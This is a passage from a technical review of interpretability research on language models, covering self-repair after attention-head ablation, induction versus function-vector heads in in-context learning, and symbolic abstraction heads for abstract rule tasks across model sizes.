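The three smaller models restored more than they lost, while the three larger ones restored less than half. Self-repair seems to drop abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than decline steadily. At 410 million parameters, most of the repair came from weaker suppression, but at 1 and 1.4 billion, nearly all of it came from other heads.

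Backup heads become more numerous as models grow. Gupta and colleagues found that the smallest set of heads accounting for 90% of the positive response contained 9 heads at 410 million parameters and 34 at 12 billion, which is about 2.4% of all heads in both models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, which has the fewest heads of the six, a single head was enough to reach 90%. That model also repaired more than any other, so a large supply of heads isn't what makes repair effective.

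The 34 responding heads achieve little together. When Gupta and colleagues held them at their normal outputs in a further test, the loss at 12 billion parameters grew by 0.30, although the net contribution of all the other heads had been only 0.07. One explanation the researchers offer but haven't tested is that some heads push the answer back up while others push it down.

Indirect damage also contributes to the loss. With both the backup heads and the suppressing heads held fixed in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss was 1.77 logits, twice the direct effect that had been removed. Letting those heads respond reduced the loss to 0.48. This reduction of 1.29 logits was larger than in any of the smaller models, so the model's low repair score doesn't mean that it lacked a response. In the two largest models the reduction was only 0.34 and 0.44 logits, so the evidence for weaker compensation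 is better at 6.9 and 12 billion parameters than at 2.8 billion.

The trend has some support outside Pythia. Gupta and colleagues also damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. In Pythia, the share of the lost direct effect that reached the answer rose from 55% at 410 million parameters to 91% at 12 billion, with some variation in between. In OPT, another open model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million to 98% at 6.7 billion. But when Gupta and colleagues removed half of all eligible heads at random, repair showed no consistent trend with size.

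These results come from one task with templated sentences and one training run per model, so another 1.4-billion-parameter model might not overcorrect. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the lost logit in its middle layers, compared with 32% in the almost equally large Pythia-6.9B. The two experiments differ in task, metric and what they removed, any of which could explain the gap.

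One result points weakly in the opposite direction. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports on heads that help Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Removing such heads from the 410-million-parameter model had a small effect on average and none at the layer that performed best. This may be because the heads overlap in function, as the paper suggests, or because they contributed little to begin with.

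### Takeover or release

Whether self-repair should grow with model size depends partly on what self-repair is. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to compensate for a removed one were already opposing it in the intact model, and that ablation just releases that opposition, without any component taking over.

They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues didn't delete these neurons. They adjusted the signal in small steps, on a scale λ where 1 is its normal value, 0 carries no information about truth, and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. For most of the later units they measured, the contribution to the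 verdict was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, so it works against the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.5. An experimenter who saw only these two points might conclude that a backup had switched on, even though the unit was responding in proportion throughout.

Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them with a negative slope. Lines fitted to the responses at three values of λ also predicted the responses at intermediate values fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could respond followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

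These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least within the normal range of the signal. They are weaker evidence against the existence of backups, because a unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 fits the line perfectly but contributes nothing in the intact model and 1.0 once the signal is gone. Most people would still call that unit a backup. The 52 to 16 split isn't representative, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

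Gupta and colleagues blocked the removed heads' output from reaching the later heads but let every other component receive it. The suppressing heads still reduced their suppression, as expected if they react to that output directly. The backup heads barely responded, so they must depend on wider changes in the model.

Rushing and Nanda suggest how backups could arise without serving any purpose. If each layer refines a draft prediction from earlier layers, a later head that can move names will do so only when no earlier head has. They found that some backup name movers in GPT-2 small do move names on other kinds of text. When they gave the backups the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups started moving names on this task too. They also point to evidence against the idea, such as S-inhibition heads, whose work can't easily be spread over many layers.

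If much of self-repair is released suppression, it should depend on how much suppression a model has. In Pythia-410M, the two main suppressing heads take away about 25% of the final logit difference, while the two that Gupta and colleagues examined in Pythia-12B take away about 5%. They used two heads at every size, so they may have missed suppression spread over more heads in the larger models. Their figures for total repair don't depend on this choice.

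### How self-repair biases ablation

Ablation measures only the loss that remains after repair. In the worked example, a head that contributes 2.0 gets a score of 0.6. Its backup gets a score near zero because it does almost nothing until the first head is removed. A search that removes one head at a time can therefore underestimate both.

Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair ruins most circuit searches. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when repair hides some of their effect. Components near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit are the ones likely to be misclassified.

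Self-repair is a bigger problem for comparisons between model sizes, because the share of a head's importance that it hides varies from model to model. Ablation alone makes the name-retrieving heads look slightly harmful in Pythia-410M and quite important in Pythia-12B, although Gupta and colleagues removed nearly the same direct effect from both. On this task, ablation therefore hid more of the heads' importance in the smaller models. The overcorrection in Pythia-1B also fits the small rise in accuracy that Xu saw after removing that model's name movers.

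The simplest precaution is to report a component's direct effect next to its ablation result, since a large gap between them reveals repair. The direct effect can't replace ablation, because it misses components that act through other components. Researchers can also stop the rest of the model from reacting to the ablation by freezing the normalization factor or by path patching.

The value used to replace a head's output also matters. Rushing and Nanda advise against zeros because they disturb the size of the final vector most. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeros changed the normalization in the direction of repair on every token they examined, while outputs taken from other text did so on 91% of tokens. Ahmad and colleagues object that zeros, averages and outputs from other text all remove an uncontrolled amount of the signal, and that this amount differs from prompt to prompt. They recommend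 varying the amount deliberately.

Gong and colleagues find backup heads by removing each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They count a head as a backup if removing it does much more damage the second time. Given the three name movers in GPT-2 small, this method ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tried that examines only the intact model. The method still places some heads that aren't among the eight known backups at the top of its list. It also requires knowing the main heads in advance, which is harder in a large model whose circuit nobody has traced. In eight models other than GPT-2, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than the same number of random heads.

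An ablation can also remove something that many heads share. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights alone to find two directions in the residual stream that heads rely on for copying. Deleting them destroyed 82% to 96% of the models' ability to copy earlier text in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

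## In-context learning by induction heads and function-vector heads

In few-shot learning, a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", which it could not have copied from the prompt. Researchers have traced this ability to two kinds of attention head, and which kind matters more seems to depend on the size of the model.

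### The case for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in large models. They suggested that heads which match identical tokens and copy what came next could also match similar tokens and predict something similar to what came next.

They measured in-context learning on ordinary text, by how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th token and the 500th:

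token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The loss is the model's average prediction error, so a larger difference means the model gains more from the extra context. The name and sign of this measure come from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). Olsson and colleagues called it the in-context learning score and subtracted in the opposite order.

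Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which it formed induction heads and acquired most of its in-context learning. This phase was visible as a bump in the loss. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Some heads that passed the random-token test also matched more abstract patterns. The measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, which they took as a sign that the mechanism was the same at every size.

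They graded their own evidence like this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

In large models, other changes during the same phase of training could produce the correlations, and smooth measurements don't rule out a gradual shift to another mechanism.

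### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) independently identified another candidate mechanism, the function vector, which compactly encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. To build one for antonyms, a researcher records the outputs of a few attention heads on many antonym prompts, averages each head's output and adds the averages. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model produce antonyms even when the prompt has no useful examples. The heads that supply the vector are called function-vector heads.

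Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in a model a score for each mechanism. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀:

S_ind(a) = Σ_i A(r′_i → r_{i+1})

Here A is head *a*'s attention from the second occurrence of a token to the token that followed its first occurrence. The score is this attention averaged over 1,000 sequences and divided by the head's total attention, so it runs from 0 to 1.

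For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt with ten examples. In the short prompt above, that would give "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", which no longer demonstrates antonyms. They then replaced one head's output with its average on correct prompts for the task:

S_FV(a) = P(y | shuffled prompt, a's output replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

where y is the right answer. A score of 0.05 would mean that this single replacement raised the probability of "dirty" by 5 percentage points.

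The induction score measures where a head attends on random tokens, while the function-vector score measures how a head's output affects the answer on few-shot tasks. Heads chosen by the function-vector score therefore have an advantage in any test of few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt limited this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and using 19 others to test the effect of removing heads, but some of it remains because both sets consist of few-shot tasks.

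### Removing each kind of head

The study covers 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. In each model, Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than the induction heads.

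A head's induction and function-vector scores are still correlated. In most of the models, the typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the typical induction head ranks about as high by function-vector score. Removing many heads with high induction scores will therefore remove some that also carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each output with its average, and tested the model on prompts with ten examples. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random heads, consistent with Bansal and colleagues (2023) and Crosbie and Shutova (2024). The effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads converged as more heads were removed, because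 the two sets increasingly overlapped.

The researchers then removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads while keeping the top 2% of induction heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads now harmed few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still did serious harm, and the gap widened with model size. Replacing the removed heads' outputs with zeros or with outputs from other heads gave similar results to replacing them with averages.

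In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. That model has only 48 heads, so 2% of them is a single head, and its function-vector scores are very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. The two kinds may therefore matter about equally only because neither does much, and a model that solves few of the tasks also has little accuracy to lose. The contrast among the larger models is more informative than this result.

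Self-repair could also contribute to the trend. It is weaker in the larger Pythia models when they identify the indirect object. If it is also weaker in larger models on few-shot tasks, removing function-vector heads would hurt their performance more, even if the heads contributed equally at every size. Weaker self-repair wouldn't explain why induction heads become less important, though.

Removing induction heads with exclusion also left some induction in these models. Wang tested how much a model gains from seeing a block of random tokens a second time. Removing the five heads with the strongest induction pattern eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of that gain, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, it took removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads to eliminate 97%. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to about 200 heads in a model of that size, but they kept about 20 function-vector heads, which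 also tend to score well on induction. Their result shows that larger models don't need the heads that only do induction for few-shot tasks, but it doesn't show that few-shot learning involves no induction.

### Why the two measures give opposite answers

The order reverses for the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

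Part of the reason is that the measure is a subtraction. Damage that is equally large at token 50 and token 500 cancels out, as these invented losses show:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads removed | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.05 | 2.75 | 0.30 |

Removing the function-vector heads does more harm at both positions, yet only the induction heads seem to matter for in-context learning.

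Real models behave much like this. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed 9% of the heads from an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer and measured the extra loss at each position. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss from early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position but never became as large. Even so, removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more.

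The two measures can move in opposite directions during training. In the models that Kapl and colleagues trained, few-shot performance rose while the token-loss difference fell. The difference fell because the models' predictions improved faster for early tokens than for later ones, so the models had less to gain from context.

Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference also depend on different abilities. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so a head that copies them helps more as the text gets longer. Many few-shot tasks instead need a word that isn't in the prompt, like the antonym of "clean". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues distinguished these two ideas of in-context learning and chose the token-loss measure because it was more general, though they acknowledged that it didn't isolate specific behaviors. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when the two measures are considered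 separately. Induction heads matter more for improving predictions over the course of a text, while function-vector heads matter more for learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues' broader suggestion that induction heads also explain few-shot learning remains in dispute.

### How one kind of head turns into the other

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply, then leveled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion tokens, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. These timings are approximate because there were only eight snapshots.

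Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before strong function-vector heads did, and then kept improving gradually. This is evidence for Olsson and colleagues' view, at least for early training.

Many heads that became strong function-vector heads started with high induction scores, comparable to those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

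They offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism. The model would learn copying first because it is easier, then build on it to develop the more effective function-vector mechanism, which replaces induction in some heads. This would explain the order in which the heads appear, why some heads change from induction to function-vector but not the reverse, and why removing pure induction heads at the end of training has little effect. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

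The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because they perform several functions, even though they can still do induction. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurts performance substantially. This objection isn't decisive, because the induction score they use detects only matches between identical tokens. A head that matched examples by meaning could do a kind of induction and still get a low score.

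A better test of the first conjecture would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop. Yin and Steinhardt proposed this experiment but didn't run it.

### Scores that don't follow model size

Function-vector heads may become more important as models grow, but Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in function-vector scores with size. The highest maximum scores were in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, in the middle of the size range. Induction scores were similar at every size.

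They suggest that the size of each head's output may matter more than the size of the model. Heads in Pythia 1B and 1.4B work with vectors of 256 and 128 numbers, compared with 64 to 80 in other models with a similar parameter count. In a related test, the researchers added whole function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers, which restored most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling in most models. The only clear failure was Pythia-2.8B, whose heads work with vectors of just 80 numbers.

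Llama 2 doesn't fit this explanation. It has the same number of layers and heads and the same head size as Pythia-6.9B, but its function-vector scores are very low. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that a difference in architecture is the cause but haven't tested this. The two models' training data also differ. Even so, removing function-vector heads from Llama 2 hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

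Part of the mismatch may arise because the score measures how much one head can restore by itself when the examples are useless, while removal measures how much worse the model does when many heads are missing at once. If a larger model spread the task encoding over more heads, each could have a modest score even though the group remained essential. The score is also a difference in probability, so it depends on the starting probability.

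Kapl and colleagues give another reason not to treat function-vector scores as a measure of ability. One of their 3-billion-parameter models ended training with lower scores than the ordinary transformer but better few-shot performance.

### Tests on newer and larger models

Kapl and colleagues built that model by starting with four layers and repeatedly duplicating layers from the middle of the network, letting the copies train separately, until it had 36. The ordinary transformer had 36 layers from the start. A third model ran one block of eight layers twice, which gave it the same depth with fewer parameters. The researchers trained all three on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

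Kapl and colleagues repeated the removals with exclusion on these models, using 19 few-shot tasks. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. This confirms the split in models that Yin and Steinhardt didn't study. But when Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the heads, removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The grown model has as many parameters as the ordinary one, so the balance between the two mechanisms can shift without a change in size.

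Kapl and colleagues traced the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads back through training and found that 10 of them came from duplicating just two heads in the original four layers. Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads.

Function vectors also exist in much larger models. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found them in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. As in the smaller models, only a few heads had a measurable effect. Opiełka and colleagues didn't compare these heads with induction heads, so the trend Yin and Steinhardt reported remains untested at 70 billion parameters.

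Their results do suggest that a function vector encodes the form of the expected answer as well as the task. Vectors for the same concept were nearly unrelated when they came from prompts in different formats. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, a vector from ordinary antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 percentage points, while one from multiple-choice antonym prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from French prompts pushed the larger models toward French words but had little such effect on the smaller ones.

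Different heads represented the concept more consistently across formats. At most four of the top 20 heads of each type overlapped in any model. These concept heads encoded the task more abstractly, but they had less influence on the answer when the formats matched.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, split few-shot learning differently, into recognizing the possible labels (such as "positive" and "negative" for a movie review) and choosing the right one. They scored heads separately for these two jobs in models of up to 34 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognizing the possible labels but only in about the top 50% for choosing between them.

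This suggests that induction heads help mainly by keeping the model to the right set of answers, so removing them would hurt performance even if they did little to pick the correct one. But the result depends on ranking the heads, and those that rank high as one type may have their effect because of something they share with the other type. Yang and colleagues also found that the recognition heads were clearly deeper in the model than the induction heads. They see this as a partial challenge to Yin and Steinhardt, who found only a slight difference in depth between function-vector heads and induction heads.

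*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing several top induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B makes it do worse on pattern tasks with ten examples, though removing just one has little effect. This drop fits either view unless the removed heads have low function-vector scores.

Some heads may belong to neither group. In off-by-one addition, the examples follow a false rule such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, so the expected answer to 3 + 3 is 7. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces the ability to follow this rule to a circuit built like the induction circuit, except that its heads carry the step "add one" instead of a token. Each head contributes a different piece of that step. The same structure appears in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and, less clearly, in Mistral 7B. These heads don't overlap with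 the function-vector heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes another variant, in which heads copy whole concepts that span several tokens.

### Induction by class instead of by token

The most detailed account of few-shot learning in recent models again involves induction, but in a more abstract form. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. They traced the circuit in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B).

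Heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence and record at the label whether the sentence was pleasant or unpleasant. When the model reaches the new sentence, it computes that sentence's class. Heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare this class with those recorded at the labels and copy the labels that match. An ordinary induction head does the same with identical tokens, so Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match on class.

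Patching the outputs of 20 readers between two prompts with different correct answers produced about 60% of the total effect on the answer in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3, and about half in Llama.

These readers resemble the approximate pattern matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind, but the random-token test may not identify them. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao removed the 16 heads selected by a standard induction score, and the model's preference for the right label rose by about one nat, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The removed heads had been keeping the readers' attention off the labels. This is one reason why removing heads with high induction scores might do little harm to few-shot learning, even in a model that relies on a form of induction.

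In Gao and Gao's circuit in Qwen3-4B, two heads write the class of the new sentence. Gao and Gao also regard this signal as the same kind of object as a function vector. The comparison is loose, because a function vector encodes a task that stays the same for every query, while this signal depends on the query.

They then looked for readers in four sizes of Qwen3 by removing heads one at a time. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. The last column shows the margin when the labels are real words with swapped meanings, such as "food" after sentences about animals.

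| Qwen3 model | Heads tested | Readers found | Sum of their effects | Largest reader, share of margin | Margin with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 288 | 70 | −2.1 | 22% | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 288 | 48 | −2.6 | 18% | +0.14 |
| 4B | 640 | 89 | −4.7 | 18% | +0.35 |
| 8B | 640 | 103 | −5.9 | 15% | +1.05 |

All four models have readers, and the readers' combined effect grows with model size, but their number doesn't grow steadily. It falls from 70 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 48 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with the same number of heads tested in each. The smallest model has the highest share of readers among the heads tested.

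The last column matches a finding by Wei and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* that only large models follow examples that contradict the meaning of the labels. In Qwen3-0.6B, the examples and the words' meanings have about equal influence, so the margin is close to zero. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both have more influence, but the examples have the most. To explain this, Gao and Gao point to a group of heads that suppress the influence of word meaning, whose combined effect rises from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. But the readers' effect also rises with each increase in model size, so we can't distinguish between the two explanations with only four models.

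The four models may also not be independent evidence. The five strongest readers in the 4-billion and 8-billion models have the same layer and head numbers. The task alone can't explain this, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Gao and Gao name initialization and data order as other possible causes.

Size doesn't fully determine whether a model develops readers. In training snapshots of OLMo-2, Gao and Gao saw the 7-billion-parameter model learn to copy repeated labels before it learned to match sentences by class. The 1-billion-parameter model never developed readers or learned the task, although the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has them.

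## Abstract rules, syllogisms and multiple-choice questions

Even GPT-2 small can identify an indirect object, so studying that task can't reveal a mechanism that only larger models have. Researchers have also traced circuits for three tasks that the smallest models do badly: inferring a rule from meaningless tokens, completing a syllogism, and giving the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A small model may fail at these tasks because it has too few parameters, or because its training did too little to reward learning them.

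### A rule over meaningless tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with two complete examples of a rule and an unfinished third. With slashes for line breaks, one prompt reads

iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^

In both examples the third token repeats the first, a rule called ABA, so the model should continue with "ks". Under the ABB rule, the third token repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". The tokens are random and no two examples share any, so word associations from training don't help. Ordinary induction doesn't help much either, because a head that matched the final "^" with earlier ones would favor the tokens that followed them, which include "ilege", "yi" and "ixe" but not "ks".

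Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each, answered 95% of 2,000 such prompts correctly. Yang and colleagues propose that it finds the answer in three stages, each with its own type of attention head.

| Type of head | Layers | Active at | Attends to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | second "iac", second "ptest" | first "iac", first "ptest" | the role A |
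| Symbolic induction | middle | final "^" | second "iac", second "ptest" | A as the role of the next token |
| Retrieval | late | final "^" | "ks" | the token "ks" |

In the first stage, a symbol abstraction head at the second "iac" attends to the earlier copy of that token, at the start of the example. It copies the earlier token's position ("first in the example") but not the token itself. At the second "ptest", the earlier copy is also first in its example, so the head produces the same output even though the two tokens are unrelated. This shared output works like a variable, A, that can stand for any token.

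At the end of the prompt, the symbolic induction heads collect this variable from the two examples and predict that the next token will also have role A. The retrieval heads then find the token with that role in the unfinished example and copy it. This step works only if the model has already attached role A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that it does so by adding a vector for the role to the residual stream at that token's position.

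### How patching separates roles from tokens

In a normal prompt the role and the token change together, so a patch that changes the answer could be carrying either. Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts that separate them. (The table leaves out the "^" marks.)

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination, ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
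| Source for roles, ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Source for tokens, ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The first two prompts have the same right answer, and their examples end in the same tokens. Suppose we copy a head's output at the second "iac" from the ABB source run into the destination run. If that output encodes only the token, nothing should change, because the token is "iac" in both prompts. If it encodes the role, the destination run now contains evidence for ABB, and the model should apply that rule to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe".

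The same pair of prompts reveals the symbolic induction heads when the patch is at the final "^". To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues patched from the third prompt, which follows the same rule but has a different answer. Each head's score is the change its patch causes in the gap between two logits:

s = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") after the patch − (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") before it

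They averaged this score over 200 prompts, half for each rule, and kept only heads whose scores were too high to be explained by chance, allowing for the thousands of heads tested. Fairly few heads passed. They appeared across the layers in the predicted order, and their attention mostly matched the table of stages. The attention was more focused in the second example than in the first.

For each type of head, Yang and colleagues removed heads in order of score, highest first, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result. Because the removals accumulate, a few backup heads could delay the fall but not prevent it. The researchers measured the damage only on this task, so the same removals may have harmed unrelated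 abilities too.

### How symbolic the mechanism is

The roles aren't perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found that the symbol abstraction heads produced similar outputs mainly when the role was the same, but also somewhat when the token was the same (correlations of 0.56 and 0.24 with the two predicted patterns). A simple classifier trained on these outputs still told the two roles apart 98.6% of the time on tokens it hadn't seen. Part of the output therefore encodes the role independently of the token, as the proposed mechanism requires.

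The second stage is also less like ordinary induction than its name suggests. An ordinary induction head matches on the preceding item, so a symbolic version would match on the preceding variable. Under the rules ABA and ABB, this would look the same as matching on position within the example, so Yang and colleagues added longer rules, such as AABA and ABCB. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads correlated more strongly with position (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29). The heads seem to look up which variable occupied the same position in earlier examples. That is enough for this task, but it is simpler than working out a rule from a sequence of variables, and it might not work if the examples varied in length.

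Symbolic induction heads aren't the standard induction heads. Across all the heads in the model, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.11 with standard induction scores but 0.86 with function-vector scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. If so, this would explain what some function-vector heads compute. But they measured the symbolic induction and function-vector scores on ABA and ABB prompts, at the same position, by replacing the same outputs, so some correlation was to be expected.

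Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two less artificial tasks. In one, the model had to change a string of letters as in the examples, for instance from "i j k" to "i j l". In the other, it had to complete word pairs that were either synonyms or antonyms. They found the same three stages in both tasks, but not always the same heads. For word pairs, the heads that scored high as symbolic induction heads on synonyms tended to score low on antonyms (a correlation of −0.63). Different heads therefore carry out the same stages for different relations, rather than one general circuit doing all the reasoning.

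### Smaller models and other families

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models, this time with ten examples in each prompt. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, which range from 2 to 72 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at the task and had all three types of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly. They had some heads that passed the tests for the second and third stages but almost none for the first. When the researchers tested each rule separately, they found very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA in the GPT-2 models and none for ABB.

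These results are poor evidence that the missing stage appears between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. The models at those two sizes, GPT-2 XL and Gemma-2 2B, come from different developers and were released five years apart, and Gemma-2 was trained on far more text. Within the GPT-2 family, where the training data stayed the same, a twelvefold increase in size did not clearly improve the first stage. Yang and colleagues say only that the mechanism may need a certain scale of model or of training data.

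Among models that have the mechanism, individual heads tend to matter less in the larger ones. The table gives the approximate score of the strongest head of each type, read from the researchers' charts.

| Model | Heads in all | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 208 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 672 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1,472 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 |
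| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,560 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, the strongest head of each type has a much smaller effect in the largest model than in the smallest. Gemma-2 shows the same decline for symbol abstraction but not for symbolic induction. This would be consistent with larger models keeping the same stages but spreading each one over more heads. The comparison is rough, though, because the scores are differences between logits, which can be on different scales in different models.

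### The same heads in small models trained for the task

If GPT-2 lacks symbol abstraction heads because it is too small, a model of the same design should lack them whatever its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models from scratch using the configuration of GPT-2 small. The models had between 86 and 94 million parameters, depending on the vocabulary. They were trained only on sequences like "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22", which contain one complete example of a pattern and one unfinished example. Here the complete example, "tok13 tok49 tok49", follows the pattern ABB, so the token that completes "tok7 tok22" is "tok22".

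Three heads in the first layer passed the tests that Yang and colleagues had used to identify symbol abstraction heads, so a network of this size can form them. *Emergence of Symbolic Abstraction Heads for In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an even smaller model, with two layers, can learn an abstract template and use it to complete new sequences.

The rest of the mechanism was different, as Li and Webb's models had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. In the early layers, the final position held both tokens of the unfinished example, each in a separate set of directions for its role. Later layers rotated these directions by an amount that depended on the rule, so that the right token ended up where the output layer would read it. Classifiers trained on ABA prompts supported this account. When tested on ABB prompts, they identified the tokens' roles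 in the first five layers and the right answer in the last five.

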